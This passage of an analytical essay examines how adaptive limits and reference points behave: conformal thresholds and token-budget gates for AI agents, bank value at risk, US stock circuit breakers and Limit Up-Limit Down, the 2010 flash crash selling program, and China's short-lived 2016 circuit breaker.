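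The guarantee gives no protection at the moment of change. An average error rate of 5 per cent over several years can include no errors in calm periods and a long run of them in a crisis. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that their bound on the long-run average provides no information about coverage at a single time step. They tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks and found that it performed well on all of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae, where a fixed threshold failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis. However, they measured coverage over 500 trading days at a time, about two years, so a few bad weeks would hardly show. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods under much weaker assumptions, but the threshold still responds only after errors have started.

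A more serious problem with using this rule to limit actions is that every breach counts as a sign that the threshold is too low. With the settings above, 11 breaches in a row push α(t) below zero, and the threshold then becomes infinite. The proof depends on this, because an infinite threshold stops the errors from accumulating. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses the same rule for safety analysis, states the guarantee only for a version that lets α(t) go outside its normal range. So if a fault made the purchasing agent overspend such a limit 11 times in a row, the agent would no longer have a spending limit.

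Adding an absolute ceiling would prevent that, but the designer would lose the long-run guarantee. This is probably a good trade, since the guarantee concerns how many actions exceed the limit, not how many of them are harmful.

### Tests on AI agents

The same rule is safer when it adjusts a forecast rather than the budget. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a spending gate that predicts how many tokens an agent's next action will use, adds a margin based on past forecast errors, and allows the action only if the total fits within the remaining budget. A run of actions that use more tokens than predicted widens the margin, which makes the gate stricter without changing the budget.

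To test the effect of a change in workload, Besanson set the margin on short conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT exchanges and then applied it to long ones. The target was for actual use to stay within the predicted maximum 90 per cent of the time. With a fixed margin, it did so 98.8 per cent of the time because the predicted maximum was now too high, which meant the gate would reject actions the budget could cover. The update rule of Gibbs and Candès brought the figure back to 90.0 per cent. Besanson only replayed token counts, without running any agents, and tested a single change in one direction.

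An agent's conditions can also change during a single run, even if the outside world stays the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the later steps of a run may differ from the data used to calibrate the earlier ones, and that good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration for the whole run. Besanson's data show how this can happen with costs. In every run in a sample of 3,000 recorded coding-agent runs, with a median length of 61 turns, total prompt tokens grew more than proportionally with the number of turns. Each successive step costs more when an agent resends everything accumulated so far, so a per-step limit calibrated on the first ten steps would tend to stop normal work later in the run.

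When several agents share a space, setting a new limit can itself change the conditions. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating the agents' safety margins may alter their behaviour, so the guarantee calculated from their old behaviour may no longer hold.

### Value at risk

Agents have only a short record, but banks have used percentile limits widely since the 1990s. A bank's one-day value at risk at the 99 per cent level is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A common method of estimating it, historical simulation, applies past daily price changes, often about a year's worth, to the bank's current holdings and takes the 99th percentile of the resulting losses. Value at risk helps determine how much risk traders may take and how much capital the bank must hold.

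A year has about 250 trading days, so a bank should expect 2.5 breaches a year. If conditions stay the same and breaches are independent, an accurate model will still produce five or more by chance in about one year in nine, but ten or more in only about one year in 4,000.

Regulators set capital requirements by multiplying a bank's value at risk by a factor. *Asset Allocation under the Basel Accord Risk Measures* (2013) gives the minimum factor as 3 under the international Basel Accords. Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, explains that a bank with too many breaches of its value at risk over a year moves into a higher penalty zone, where the factor is larger. The penalty gives banks a reason not to underestimate their risk, but it applies only after the losses have occurred.

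Banks' limits did badly in the 2008 financial crisis. *Quantitative Risk Management in Volatile Markets with an Expectile-Based Framework* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that banks' own estimates from 2007 to 2009 were either too high in calm periods or breached too often in volatile ones, and that the breaches came in clusters. *Standard and stressed value at risk forecasting using dynamic Bayesian networks* (2025) also finds that models such as historical simulation have generally performed poorly in crises.

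Schmitt's test covers a more recent period, January 2018 to December 2024, which includes the market crash of early 2020. For a broad US stock index, it sets each day's limit at the 99th percentile of losses over the previous 500 days. Losses exceeded the limit on 32 of 1,751 days (1.83 per cent), when about 18 (1 per cent) would be expected.

Schmitt also tried adding the update rule of Gibbs and Candès. Over seven years, it reduced breaches to 1.48 per cent of days, but they still occurred on 2.29 per cent of days in the most volatile fifth of the period. Schmitt explains that such rules raise the limit only after a run of breaches, so some losses exceed the limit every time conditions shift from calm to stress.

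A higher baseline gives the purchasing agent more freedom, but a higher value at risk restricts the bank, so the asymmetry works in the opposite direction. With 250 days of data, the 99th percentile is the 248th value, so three very large losses are enough to raise it, but lowering it again takes 248 calmer days. The bank's limit therefore tightens quickly once a crisis has begun and loosens slowly afterwards. The danger comes before the crisis, when a long calm period has removed all the large losses from the window.

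Suppose a trading desk may hold any portfolio whose value at risk, measured as the 99th percentile loss, is at most $10 million. After a quiet year, that loss is estimated at 1 per cent of the portfolio's value, so the desk can hold $1 billion. After a turbulent year, the estimate is 3 per cent, and the desk can hold only $333 million. If turbulence begins while the desk holds the full $1 billion, its value at risk under the new conditions is $30 million, three times the limit. Critics therefore call the measure procyclical. *Asset Allocation under the Basel Accord Risk Measures* reports the objection that it tends to be low in booms and high in crises, the opposite of what regulation needs. Banks' losses in the financial crisis were well above the capital that the value-at-risk formula had required.

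In 2009, regulators responded by adding a second figure, calculated from a period of severe market stress, so that part of the capital requirement does not fall in calm years.

One argument for basing limits on recent data is that a limit that is safe in a crisis costs more the rest of the time. On 16 US stock portfolios, Schmitt found that losses exceeded the plain 500-day percentile on 3.55 per cent of days in the most volatile fifth of the period. Adding a buffer that gave more weight to recent forecast errors cut this to 1.21 per cent but raised the average value at risk by 42 per cent. A bank whose capital requirement rose in proportion would have to hold that much more capital on average to guard against a small number of very bad days.

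## The choice of reference point: stock-market circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are rules that halt trading after a large price move. A stock exchange usually decides whether a share price is abnormal by comparing it with an earlier one, called the reference price. This may be yesterday's close, this morning's first trade or the average of the last five minutes, and the choice can determine whether trading stops. US exchanges have had circuit breakers since 1988 and have changed the reference point several times, usually after a bad day in the market.

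### A limit in index points

The first market-wide circuit breakers came a year after the crash of October 1987. If the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 250 points below the previous day's close, trading in stocks, options and index futures would stop for a time. A 400-point fall would stop it for longer. The Dow was then around 2,100, so 250 points was a fall of about 12 per cent.

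The starting point moved every day, but the permitted fall was a fixed number of points. As share prices rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage of the Dow, and by November 1996 it was only 4.1 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. Neither of the two trading halts had yet occurred, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, wanted trading to stop only in declines of "historic proportions". The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points early in 1997.

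On Monday 27 October 1997, worries about market turmoil in Asia set off heavy selling in New York. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, and trading stopped for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, the Dow fell to the second trigger, which closed the market at 3:30, half an hour early. The Dow had lost 554 points, or 7.18 per cent. It fell further on Tuesday morning but finished the day up 337 points.

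The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) concluded that the first trigger had been much too low. By then a 350-point fall was only 4.54 per cent, and the Dow had fallen that far in percentage terms on 11 earlier days since 1945. The staff found little sign of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. They called the half-hour halt benign but of little use and the early close unnecessary, so both were false stops. If the exchanges had kept the first trigger at 12 per cent of the index, it would have been about 926 points that day, and trading would have continued.

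The staff also wrote that the decline was too small to test how circuit breakers would work in a more severe one. So the day provides good evidence that the trigger was set at the wrong level, but little about whether halts help in a real crash.

A false stop like this can do harm. The staff thought the early close could have led to severe losses on derivatives. In testimony in 1998, the SEC argued that markets should have an orderly close every day.

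Nobody had decided to make the limit stricter. The SEC staff recommended that regulators re-examine the thresholds periodically to keep up with the level of the market and the growing capacity of trading systems. Heavy trading had overwhelmed those systems in 1987, but ten years later they handled record volumes with few problems, so a fall of a given size was also less dangerous than before.

### From points to percentages

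In April 1998 the exchanges changed the triggers to 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the Dow. They converted these percentages into points once a quarter, using the average closing value in the month before the quarter began. This ended the erosion over years but left a smaller version of it within each quarter. Suppose the Dow averaged 10,000 in that month. The first trigger would be 1,000 points, and if the index then sank to 7,500, it would take a further fall of 13.3 per cent to reach it. The limit was therefore loosest when the market had already fallen far.

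The current rule, which dates from 2013, has no such lag because it measures each day's fall from the previous day's close. Moise and Flaherty (2017) explain in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that the exchanges also replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, a much broader index, and lowered the triggers to 7, 13 and 20 per cent. The first two triggers stop trading for 15 minutes, and the third closes the market for the day.

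| Date | First trigger | Size of the fall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points on the Dow | About 12% |
| November 1996 | 250 points on the Dow | 4.1% |
| 27 October 1997 | 350 points on the Dow | 4.54% |
| From April 1998 | 10% of the Dow, converted to points each quarter | About 10%, more after a fall within the quarter |
| From April 2013 | 7% of the S&P 500 | 7% |

Expressing the triggers as percentages did not settle how large they should be. The exchanges loosened the triggers in 1997 and 1998, then tightened them in 2013, after the crash of 6 May 2010 did not set off a market-wide halt. In 2016 an SEC advisory committee proposed loosening them again. The choice of index matters too. On 27 October 1997 the Dow lost more than 7 per cent but the S&P 500 fell 6.9 per cent, so today's rule, which uses the S&P 500, would not have stopped trading.

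A limit measured from the previous day's close also leaves out losses from earlier days. A market that fell 6 per cent a day for five days would lose 27 per cent without triggering a halt. This seems deliberate. The SEC staff wanted to reserve halts for abrupt declines in which buyers might run out, and a slow decline gives buyers time to appear.

### Limit Up-Limit Down

Market-wide halts do not protect an individual stock whose price collapses. On 6 May 2010, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those a few minutes earlier. The exchanges responded with a rule that paused trading in a stock if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. But the rule reacted to completed trades, so it could not prevent the first bad trade, and a single mistaken trade could halt a stock unnecessarily.

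Its replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, blocks the trade itself. The exchanges introduced it in stages from April 2013. Two central data processors collect the trades in each stock and calculate the average price over the past five minutes. That average becomes the reference price, which then stays put until two conditions hold:

- the running average has moved at least 1 per cent away from the reference price
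- the reference price has been in force for at least 30 seconds

The reference price therefore moves in steps. In a simulation by Moise and Flaherty, a stock opens at $100, and the reference price stays at $100 until the running average reaches $101.10 at 9:35 a.m. The reference price then jumps to $101.10.

The processors set a price band on each side:

band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

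The percentage depends on the security's closing price the previous day and on which of two tiers it belongs to. Tier 1 contains the companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, both indexes of large companies, and heavily traded exchange-traded products (funds and similar investments whose shares trade like stocks). Tier 2 contains almost everything else.

| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
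| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the percentages double for Tier 1 and for the cheaper Tier 2 stocks. Funds that use borrowing or derivatives to multiply an index's daily moves get bands multiplied by the same factor.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the body of exchanges that runs the system, gives the example of a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25. Nobody may trade it below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, the stock enters a limit state and the reference price freezes. The limit state ends if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares offered at that price or sellers withdraw them. Otherwise, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and reopens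 it with an auction, and the auction price becomes the next reference price. The same procedure applies, with buyers and sellers reversed, when a bid reaches $26.25.

The two stages deal with different problems. Fifteen seconds is often enough for new orders to fill a momentary gap in the market. In 2025, stocks entered a limit state 97,195 times, and only 11 per cent led to a pause. If the price has moved for a good reason, the auction sets a new price, which becomes the baseline without waiting for the five-minute window to fill with new trades. The purchasing agent's owner could copy this by having someone review the first blocked purchase after the second workshop opens and reset the baseline that day.

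A stock can also enter a straddle state, for example when the best offer to sell is above the upper band but the best bid is still inside the bands. Trading then stops on one side only, with no time limit, though the main exchange may declare a pause. There were more than a million straddle states in 2025. The committee regards them as a sign of wide gaps between buyers' and sellers' prices, mostly early in the day.

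### Fast and slow moves

Because the baseline is a five-minute average, the bands limit how fast a price can move but not how far. Suppose a Tier 1 stock trades evenly and falls 1.5 per cent every minute. Its price stays a little under 4 per cent below the five-minute average. The 1 per cent rule can leave the reference price up to about another percentage point behind, but the stock is still inside its 5 per cent band. After 20 minutes it has lost 26 per cent without touching the limit. If it fell 3 per cent a minute, it would reach the limit in under two minutes.

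A reference point that follows recent prices makes sense for a stock, because a price that falls for 20 minutes with willing buyers all the way down is probably responding to news. A spending limit that followed recent spending in the same way could drift upward.

Moise and Flaherty found that prices tended to return to within the old bands after a pause, so a temporary shortage of orders, not a lasting change in value, had triggered many of the pauses. However, compared with the simpler rule, pauses became rarer in Tier 1 but more common in Tier 2, and the number of cancelled trades, which they used as a proxy for obvious errors, did not fall overall. The SEC still made the system permanent in 2019. Its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* relied on staff evidence that the bands had reduced extreme, short-lived price swings. Both findings can be true because a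 price swing need not involve a trade that an exchange would later cancel.

The limit could also change when prices had not moved. Originally, the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of trading, when prices are most volatile. In Moise and Flaherty's simulation, the bands run from about $95.40 to $116.60 at 9:44 and shrink to between $100.70 and $111.30 at 9:45, so a bid of $112 that was acceptable at 9:44 is outside the limit a minute later. Moise and Flaherty found a disproportionate number of limit states and pauses in the five minutes after the change. The 2019 amendment ended the doubling at the open.

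### 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, US share prices dropped sharply as the market opened. Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading 1,278 times that day, about 30 times the daily average in 2025. Although the market was falling, 773 of the pauses stopped prices from rising and only 505 stopped them from falling.

Exchange-traded products accounted for most of the trading pauses. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* records 1,058 pauses in 327 of these products and 220 pauses in other securities. The affected products averaged more than three pauses each, while 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had none.

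Many upward pauses occurred because the system normally used the opening trade as its first reference price of the day. Suppose a fund closed at $100 on Friday, and on Monday morning the shares it owns are worth $95 per fund share. A rush of sell orders meets hardly any buyers, so the first trade is at $70, which becomes the reference price. Under the 10 per cent opening bands then in force for Tier 1, the fund may trade only between $63 and $77.

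Investors who know the fund is worth $95 want to buy, but they cannot bid above the upper band of $77. Once the highest bid has stayed at the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. If the auction reopens the fund at $77, the next upper band is $84.70, and the one after that is $93.17. It then takes three pauses in all, or about 16 minutes, before anyone can pay $95, and investors who sell in the meantime receive far less than the fund is worth. With the 5 per cent bands that applied after 9:45, the same climb would take six pauses and more than half an hour.

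The bands would have run from $90 to $110 if they had been measured from Friday's close. They would have blocked the $70 trade and allowed trades at the correct price. But if the fund had in fact lost 30 per cent of its value over the weekend, the same bands would have blocked every trade at a sensible price.

The market-wide circuit breaker had a different problem that morning, because the index value it compared with the reference point was partly out of date. The official S&P 500 index uses prices from each stock's main exchange. Many stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened late, and the index used their closing prices from Friday until they did. By 9:35, the NYSE had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of an SEC research note, reports that the index fell only 5.2 per cent. SPY,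 a large fund that tracks the same index, fell 7.8 per cent, and the value of the fund's holdings, calculated from current trades, fell 8 per cent.

The 7 per cent trigger therefore did not operate, although the market had passed it by more current measures. It is debatable whether this was a failure, because SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40 and a 15-minute halt might have interrupted the recovery.

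### Which funds halted

In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) studied why some exchange-traded funds stopped trading that day and others did not. Of the 1,569 funds on US markets, 302 had paused. Gerig and Murphy excluded funds with too little trading data and a category consisting mainly of leveraged funds, which have unusual bands. Of the 926 funds left, 231 had paused, and 180 of these first paused in the opening 15 minutes, when the bands were at their widest.

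They ranked the funds on several measures and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter:

- Funds with the largest jump in trading volume, compared with the four previous Mondays, were 7 times more likely to pause.
- Funds with the largest drop in the number of shares on offer or sought by buyers were 5 times more likely to pause.
- Funds whose daily returns had most closely followed the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to pause.
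- Funds with the highest turnover, meaning the share of the fund that changes hands on a normal day, were 3 times less likely to pause.

The third result was partly due to the first two. Funds that track the whole US market are an obvious thing to sell when investors want to get out quickly, so they had both large jumps in volume and large drops in available orders. But the relationship remained after Gerig and Murphy controlled for both, so something else was probably also involved.

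A fund's size, its average trading volume in dollars, its normal supply of orders and the volatility of its price over the previous 40 trading days had no consistent relationship with whether it paused. Giving each fund its own band, based on how much its price usually moved, would therefore probably have done little to separate the funds that paused from those that did not. The best predictors of a pause were conditions that morning and the fund's connection with everything else that investors were selling.

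Pauses also affected more expensive and heavily traded securities. In the sample, trading paused in 28 per cent of Tier 1 funds, compared with 20 per cent of Tier 2 funds. Tier 1 funds had narrower bands because their prices were expected to move less, but that expectation was wrong for many of them that morning.

Late stock openings cannot fully explain the funds' volatility. A popular explanation is that the funds lost the reference for their prices because so many of the stocks they held had not yet opened. But InvestmentNews points out that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 index was also extremely volatile, although all Nasdaq-listed stocks had opened on time.

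### Amendment 10 and the first price of the day

When a security does not trade at the open, the exchange opens it on a quotation, which is the best bid and the best offer. Under the original rules, the midpoint between the two became the first reference price. This works for a busy stock, where bid and offer are a cent or two apart, but a thinly traded stock may have almost no orders early in the morning.

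Suppose a Tier 2 stock closed at $20 and opened the next day with a bid of $5 and an offer of $21. The reference price would be the midpoint, $13, and the 20 per cent opening bands that then applied would let the stock trade only between $10.40 and $15.60. An investor who bid the previous day's price of $20 would hit the upper band and could cause a pause, even though nothing had happened to the stock. The exchanges knew about such cases before August 2015. According to Moise and Flaherty, the assessment the exchanges submitted that May already filtered for "bad opening reference prices".

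Amendment 10 replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price, or the last reported sale if there was no close. The SEC approved it in April 2016, and it took effect in July. In the example, the bands become $16 and $24, and the $20 bid falls within them.

Trading pauses then fell by more than 75 per cent, according to Hughes in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, a paper published by the SEC. Hughes compared how often pauses occurred before and after the amendment took effect, by tier and time of day. The NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* also reports a reduction of about 75 per cent in what it calls unnecessary pauses.

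Comparing two periods can mislead, because calmer markets also produce fewer pauses. But the decrease was largest in Tier 2 and in the first 30 minutes of trading, where one would expect it if the first reference price had been causing pauses. This makes a calmer market a less likely explanation. It might also have reduced early pauses more than late ones, but it would be surprising if that alone removed three-quarters of them.

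The exchanges achieved this by changing one input, which applied only to securities that opened without a trade. They left the width of the bands and the length of the pause unchanged. The amendment did not help a fund whose first trade was at an absurd price, because that trade still became the baseline.

Amendment 12, which the SEC approved in January 2017, dealt with a related problem after a pause. The NYSE illustrates the change with a stock that has price bands at $90 and $110 and has fallen to $90. The reopening auction uses $90 as its reference price, and the stock may reopen as low as $85.50, which is 5 per cent below that, or as high as $110. If the fall was a mistake, the price can recover in a single auction instead of climbing one band at a time.

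Pauses are still unusually frequent at the opening. In 2025, 17 per cent of all pauses occurred in the first 15 minutes, which make up less than 4 per cent of the trading day.

### Faulty bands on 3 June 2024

On 24 August 2015, the processors calculated the bands correctly but from wrong prices. On the morning of 3 June 2024, the processor for NYSE-listed stocks published incorrect bands, which led to pauses in up to 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, which had closed above $627,000 on the previous trading day, appeared to trade at $185.10, a fall of 99.97 per cent.

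The NYSE cancelled the erroneous Berkshire trades. The processor's operator said the fault might be connected with a new software release, and switched to a backup data centre running the previous version.

Faulty bands caused both kinds of error within the same hour. They stopped trading in stocks with nothing wrong and failed to block absurd prices for one of the most expensive shares in the world. A program that computes limits from data can itself fail, and every stock covered by the same processor depends on it. A simple check could have caught an error this large. For example, if a new price or band is less than half or more than twice the previous day's close, the system could hold the trade until someone confirms it. Stocks occasionally do double or halve overnight, but a person could handle those few cases.

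### Overnight trading

The exchanges implemented no substantive changes to Limit Up-Limit Down in 2025, even though pauses rose by 22 per cent to 10,763. The operating committee concluded that the bands did not need recalibrating. It spent much of the year on a new problem created by the exchanges' plans to extend trading through the night. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) gives the start date as 6 December.

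A five-minute average is a poor reference price overnight, when many stocks may not trade for hours. The exchange MEMX reports in *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025) that most of its members who answered a poll wanted wider price bands overnight, a different way of calculating the reference price, or both.

The solution, for now, is a baseline that stays fixed all night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), issued in August, approves bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. based on two reference prices, the official closing price and the last trade of standard size as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20 per cent below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20 per cent above the higher.

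The exchanges explain the choice in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Companies often publish important news after the market closes, so by 9 p.m. the closing price may be out of date. Suppose a stock closes at $100, the company announces excellent results, and the price reaches $130 by 7:45. Bands based on the close alone would be $80 and $120, and nobody could trade at the new price. With two reference prices, the bands are $80 and $156.

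This flexibility also allows larger errors. In the example, a mistaken sale at $85, about 35 per cent below the latest price, would go through. The errors allowed are proportionally larger still for cheap stocks, because each band must be at least $3 from its reference price if the stock closed at $1 or more. For a stock that stayed at $5, the bands are $2 and $8. For one at $2, the lower band would be below zero, so in practice there is no lower limit.

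Trading does not pause automatically when a stock's price reaches a band at night. The main exchange can halt the stock if orders keep arriving outside the bands, but the halt then lasts for the rest of the session, and the price adjusts when more people are trading. The bands end at 4 a.m. because many companies publish results before the market opens, and the exchanges did not want limits based on the previous day to stop prices from responding to those results.

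These rules are temporary. The exchanges intend to collect data on overnight trading and then propose permanent rules, probably with bands that move during the night. Those data will include no trades outside the temporary bands, because the rules prevent them. Gerig and Murphy had the same problem with the events of August 2015. They studied pauses instead of price movements because a pause cuts a movement short, and the record does not show how far the price would otherwise have gone.

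## Limits that change the activity they measure

The temporary overnight bands will shape the data that the exchanges use to design the bands that replace them. Some limits affect the data they are set from much faster. If a program may sell a fixed share of a market's trading volume, and its own sales count towards that volume, each sale raises the limit. A limit can also change behaviour before it applies, because people who expect it to stop them may hurry to act first.

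### A selling program tied to volume

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the day of the crash that led to Limit Up-Limit Down, a large investment company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its share portfolio against further losses. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, so the seller gains if the index falls. Selling all of them at once would have pushed the price down sharply, so the company used a program to spread out the sales. The program's target was to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long the sale took.

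This is a reasonable rule in ordinary conditions, since a busy market usually has more buyers. The same company had earlier sold a similar number of contracts using manual trading and programs that also used price and time. Selling the first 75,000 took more than five hours on that occasion, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published a joint explanation that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of it. The program started at 2:32 p.m. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon began reselling the contracts, mostly to each other. In 14 seconds shortly before the market's low, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200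 to their combined holdings.

Each resale counted as volume, so the program could sell more in the next minute even though few new buyers had arrived. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

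The rule used volume to measure how much the market could absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of the high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the company wanted to sell. Past that point, the intermediaries could only pass contracts on, which increased volume but not the number of contracts they could hold.

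### How the allowance feeds itself

A small model illustrates the feedback. It is not an estimate of what happened that day. Let V be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program, and S the number of contracts the program sells per minute. Suppose each contract it sells adds m contracts of further trading to the volume that the program counts. The limit is then:

S = 0.09 × (V + m × S)

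Solving for S gives the steady selling rate:

S = 0.09 × V / (1 − 0.09 × m)

If the sales cause no further trading, m is 0 and the program sells 9 per cent of V. With m = 5, the rate is 0.09 V / 0.55, or 16.4 per cent of V. As m approaches 1/0.09, or about 11.1, the denominator approaches zero and the limit no longer restrains the program, because every contract sold creates enough volume to permit the sale of another.

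The program uses trading data from the previous minute, so the rate takes time to build up. The table assumes that V = 10,000 contracts a minute and that the program sells 900 contracts in the first minute.

| Further trading per contract sold (m) | Steady rate per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 84 minutes |
| 5 | 1,636 | 47 minutes |
| 10 | 9,000 | 16 minutes |
| 12 | None, as the rate keeps rising | 11 minutes |

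In a real market m would not stay constant, and trading also increases in a crash for reasons unrelated to any one seller. But the model shows how sensitive the rule is to m. Raising m from 0 to 5 less than doubles the steady rate, while raising it from 5 to 10 multiplies the rate by more than five. A designer who tested the program in calm markets, where m is probably small, would see little sign of the problem.

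The company could have removed this feedback by basing the allowance on the volume from before the program started. An agent whose spending limit depends on its own recent spending has a slower version of the same problem.

### Did the program cause the crash?

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, objected to blaming the program. The program's 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while it ran. Bad economic and political news, particularly from Europe, had already unsettled investors, and other traders did not know how large the order was. CME Group also pointed out that the program sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. This fits the regulators' account, in which about 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45.

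The 9 per cent figure is weak evidence about the cause. The program was designed to sell 9 per cent of the volume, so its share would have been about that whether it had set off most of the other trading or none. In the model, the program's share of the volume it counts is the same for m = 0 and m = 10.

CME Group's argument is stronger for the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest and the program made less than 5 per cent of all sales. Because the limit was based on the previous minute's volume, the program's share of sales would fall when volume was rising, but volume would have had to grow by about 80 per cent a minute to explain a share that low. The program was therefore probably selling less than its limit allowed. Other sellers may still have been reacting to what it had sold earlier.

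Menkveld and Yueshen offer another explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. Normally, traders who spot a price difference between two markets buy in the cheaper one and sell in the more expensive one, which brings in buyers from outside. They present what they call suggestive evidence that this link broke down, leaving the seller to rely on buyers in the futures market alone. Both their explanation and the regulators' could be true, because a shortage of outside buyers would make it more likely that traders in the futures market kept reselling the same contracts to one another.

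These sources do not settle how much the volume rule contributed to the crash. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, so the two are not independent. CME Group was defending its own market, and it repeated in response to the case against the trader Navinder Singh Sarao that the futures market had not caused the crash (CME Group, 2015). The rule was flawed either way, because any trading the program set off would have raised its allowance.

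### China's four-day circuit breaker

Suppose the workshop's staff know that the purchasing agent stops spending at $200 a day. On a busy day they will send in their orders early, before the money runs out, and the agent will reach its limit sooner than if nobody had known. In financial markets, this is called the magnet effect. As prices approach the level at which trading stops, some investors sell to get out in time, and their selling pushes prices towards that level.

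China's securities regulator introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for share prices. It was based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. If the index moved 5 per cent in either direction from the previous day's close, trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved 7 per cent, the market would close for the day.

The index fell through both triggers on Monday 4 January, the first day the breaker was in force. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, note that the index reached the 7 per cent trigger only seven minutes after the first halt. On Thursday it fell through both triggers again, and this time, according to DW, it reached 7 per cent one minute after the halt. The market closed less than half an hour after opening, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended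 the breaker the same day.

The regulator said in its statement that the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* quotes the regulator blaming a "magnet effect" for faster declines near the triggers. Analysts cited in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the two triggers were too low and too close together. Once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of about two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a reason to do so immediately.

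The triggers were low for that market. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported that the breaker would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer alone. The true number may be higher, because that summer's prices came from a market without a breaker, and Chen and colleagues warn that such data can severely understate how often a new limit will trigger. A designer who relies on such data may set the limit too tight.

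### Why investors might sell before a halt

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* shows how a magnet effect can arise even if nobody panics. In its model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a stock's dividends will grow. They can trade continuously until the end of the day, but if the price falls by a set percentage, the market closes for the rest of the day.

Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of what optimists and pessimists think the stock is worth, weighted by their wealth. The optimists borrow to buy extra shares, knowing they can sell if the news gets worse. A closure would stop them from selling and could leave them owing more than they own, so they repay all their loans by the time the market closes. The price must then fall until the pessimists are willing to hold shares as well. At the moment of closure, it reflects only the pessimists' view, however little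 wealth they have.

The following rough example ignores the breaker's effect on the opening price. Suppose the optimists have 90 per cent of the wealth and value a share at $100, while the pessimists value it at $97. The price is about $99.70, and a 5 per cent fall, to about $94.70, would trigger the breaker. News then lowers both valuations by 3 per cent, to $97 and $94.10. Without a breaker, the price would fall to about $96.70 and trading would continue. With the breaker, the market closes because the pessimists' valuation is already below the trigger, even though the news justified a fall of only 3 per cent.

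Investors anticipate this, so the optimists reduce their borrowing before the price reaches the trigger. That lowers the price and makes it more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. The effect is negligible when the price is far from the trigger and usually grows as the price approaches it. The effect is also stronger when the pessimists hold less of the wealth, because the price then has further to fall to reach their valuation.

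The model's breaker does make very large daily price ranges less likely, though it makes medium-sized ones more likely. But Chen and colleagues deliberately start from a market with no imperfections, so there are no panics or information gaps for a pause to correct. The model can therefore show the harm a halt does, but not whether the benefits of halting outweigh that harm.

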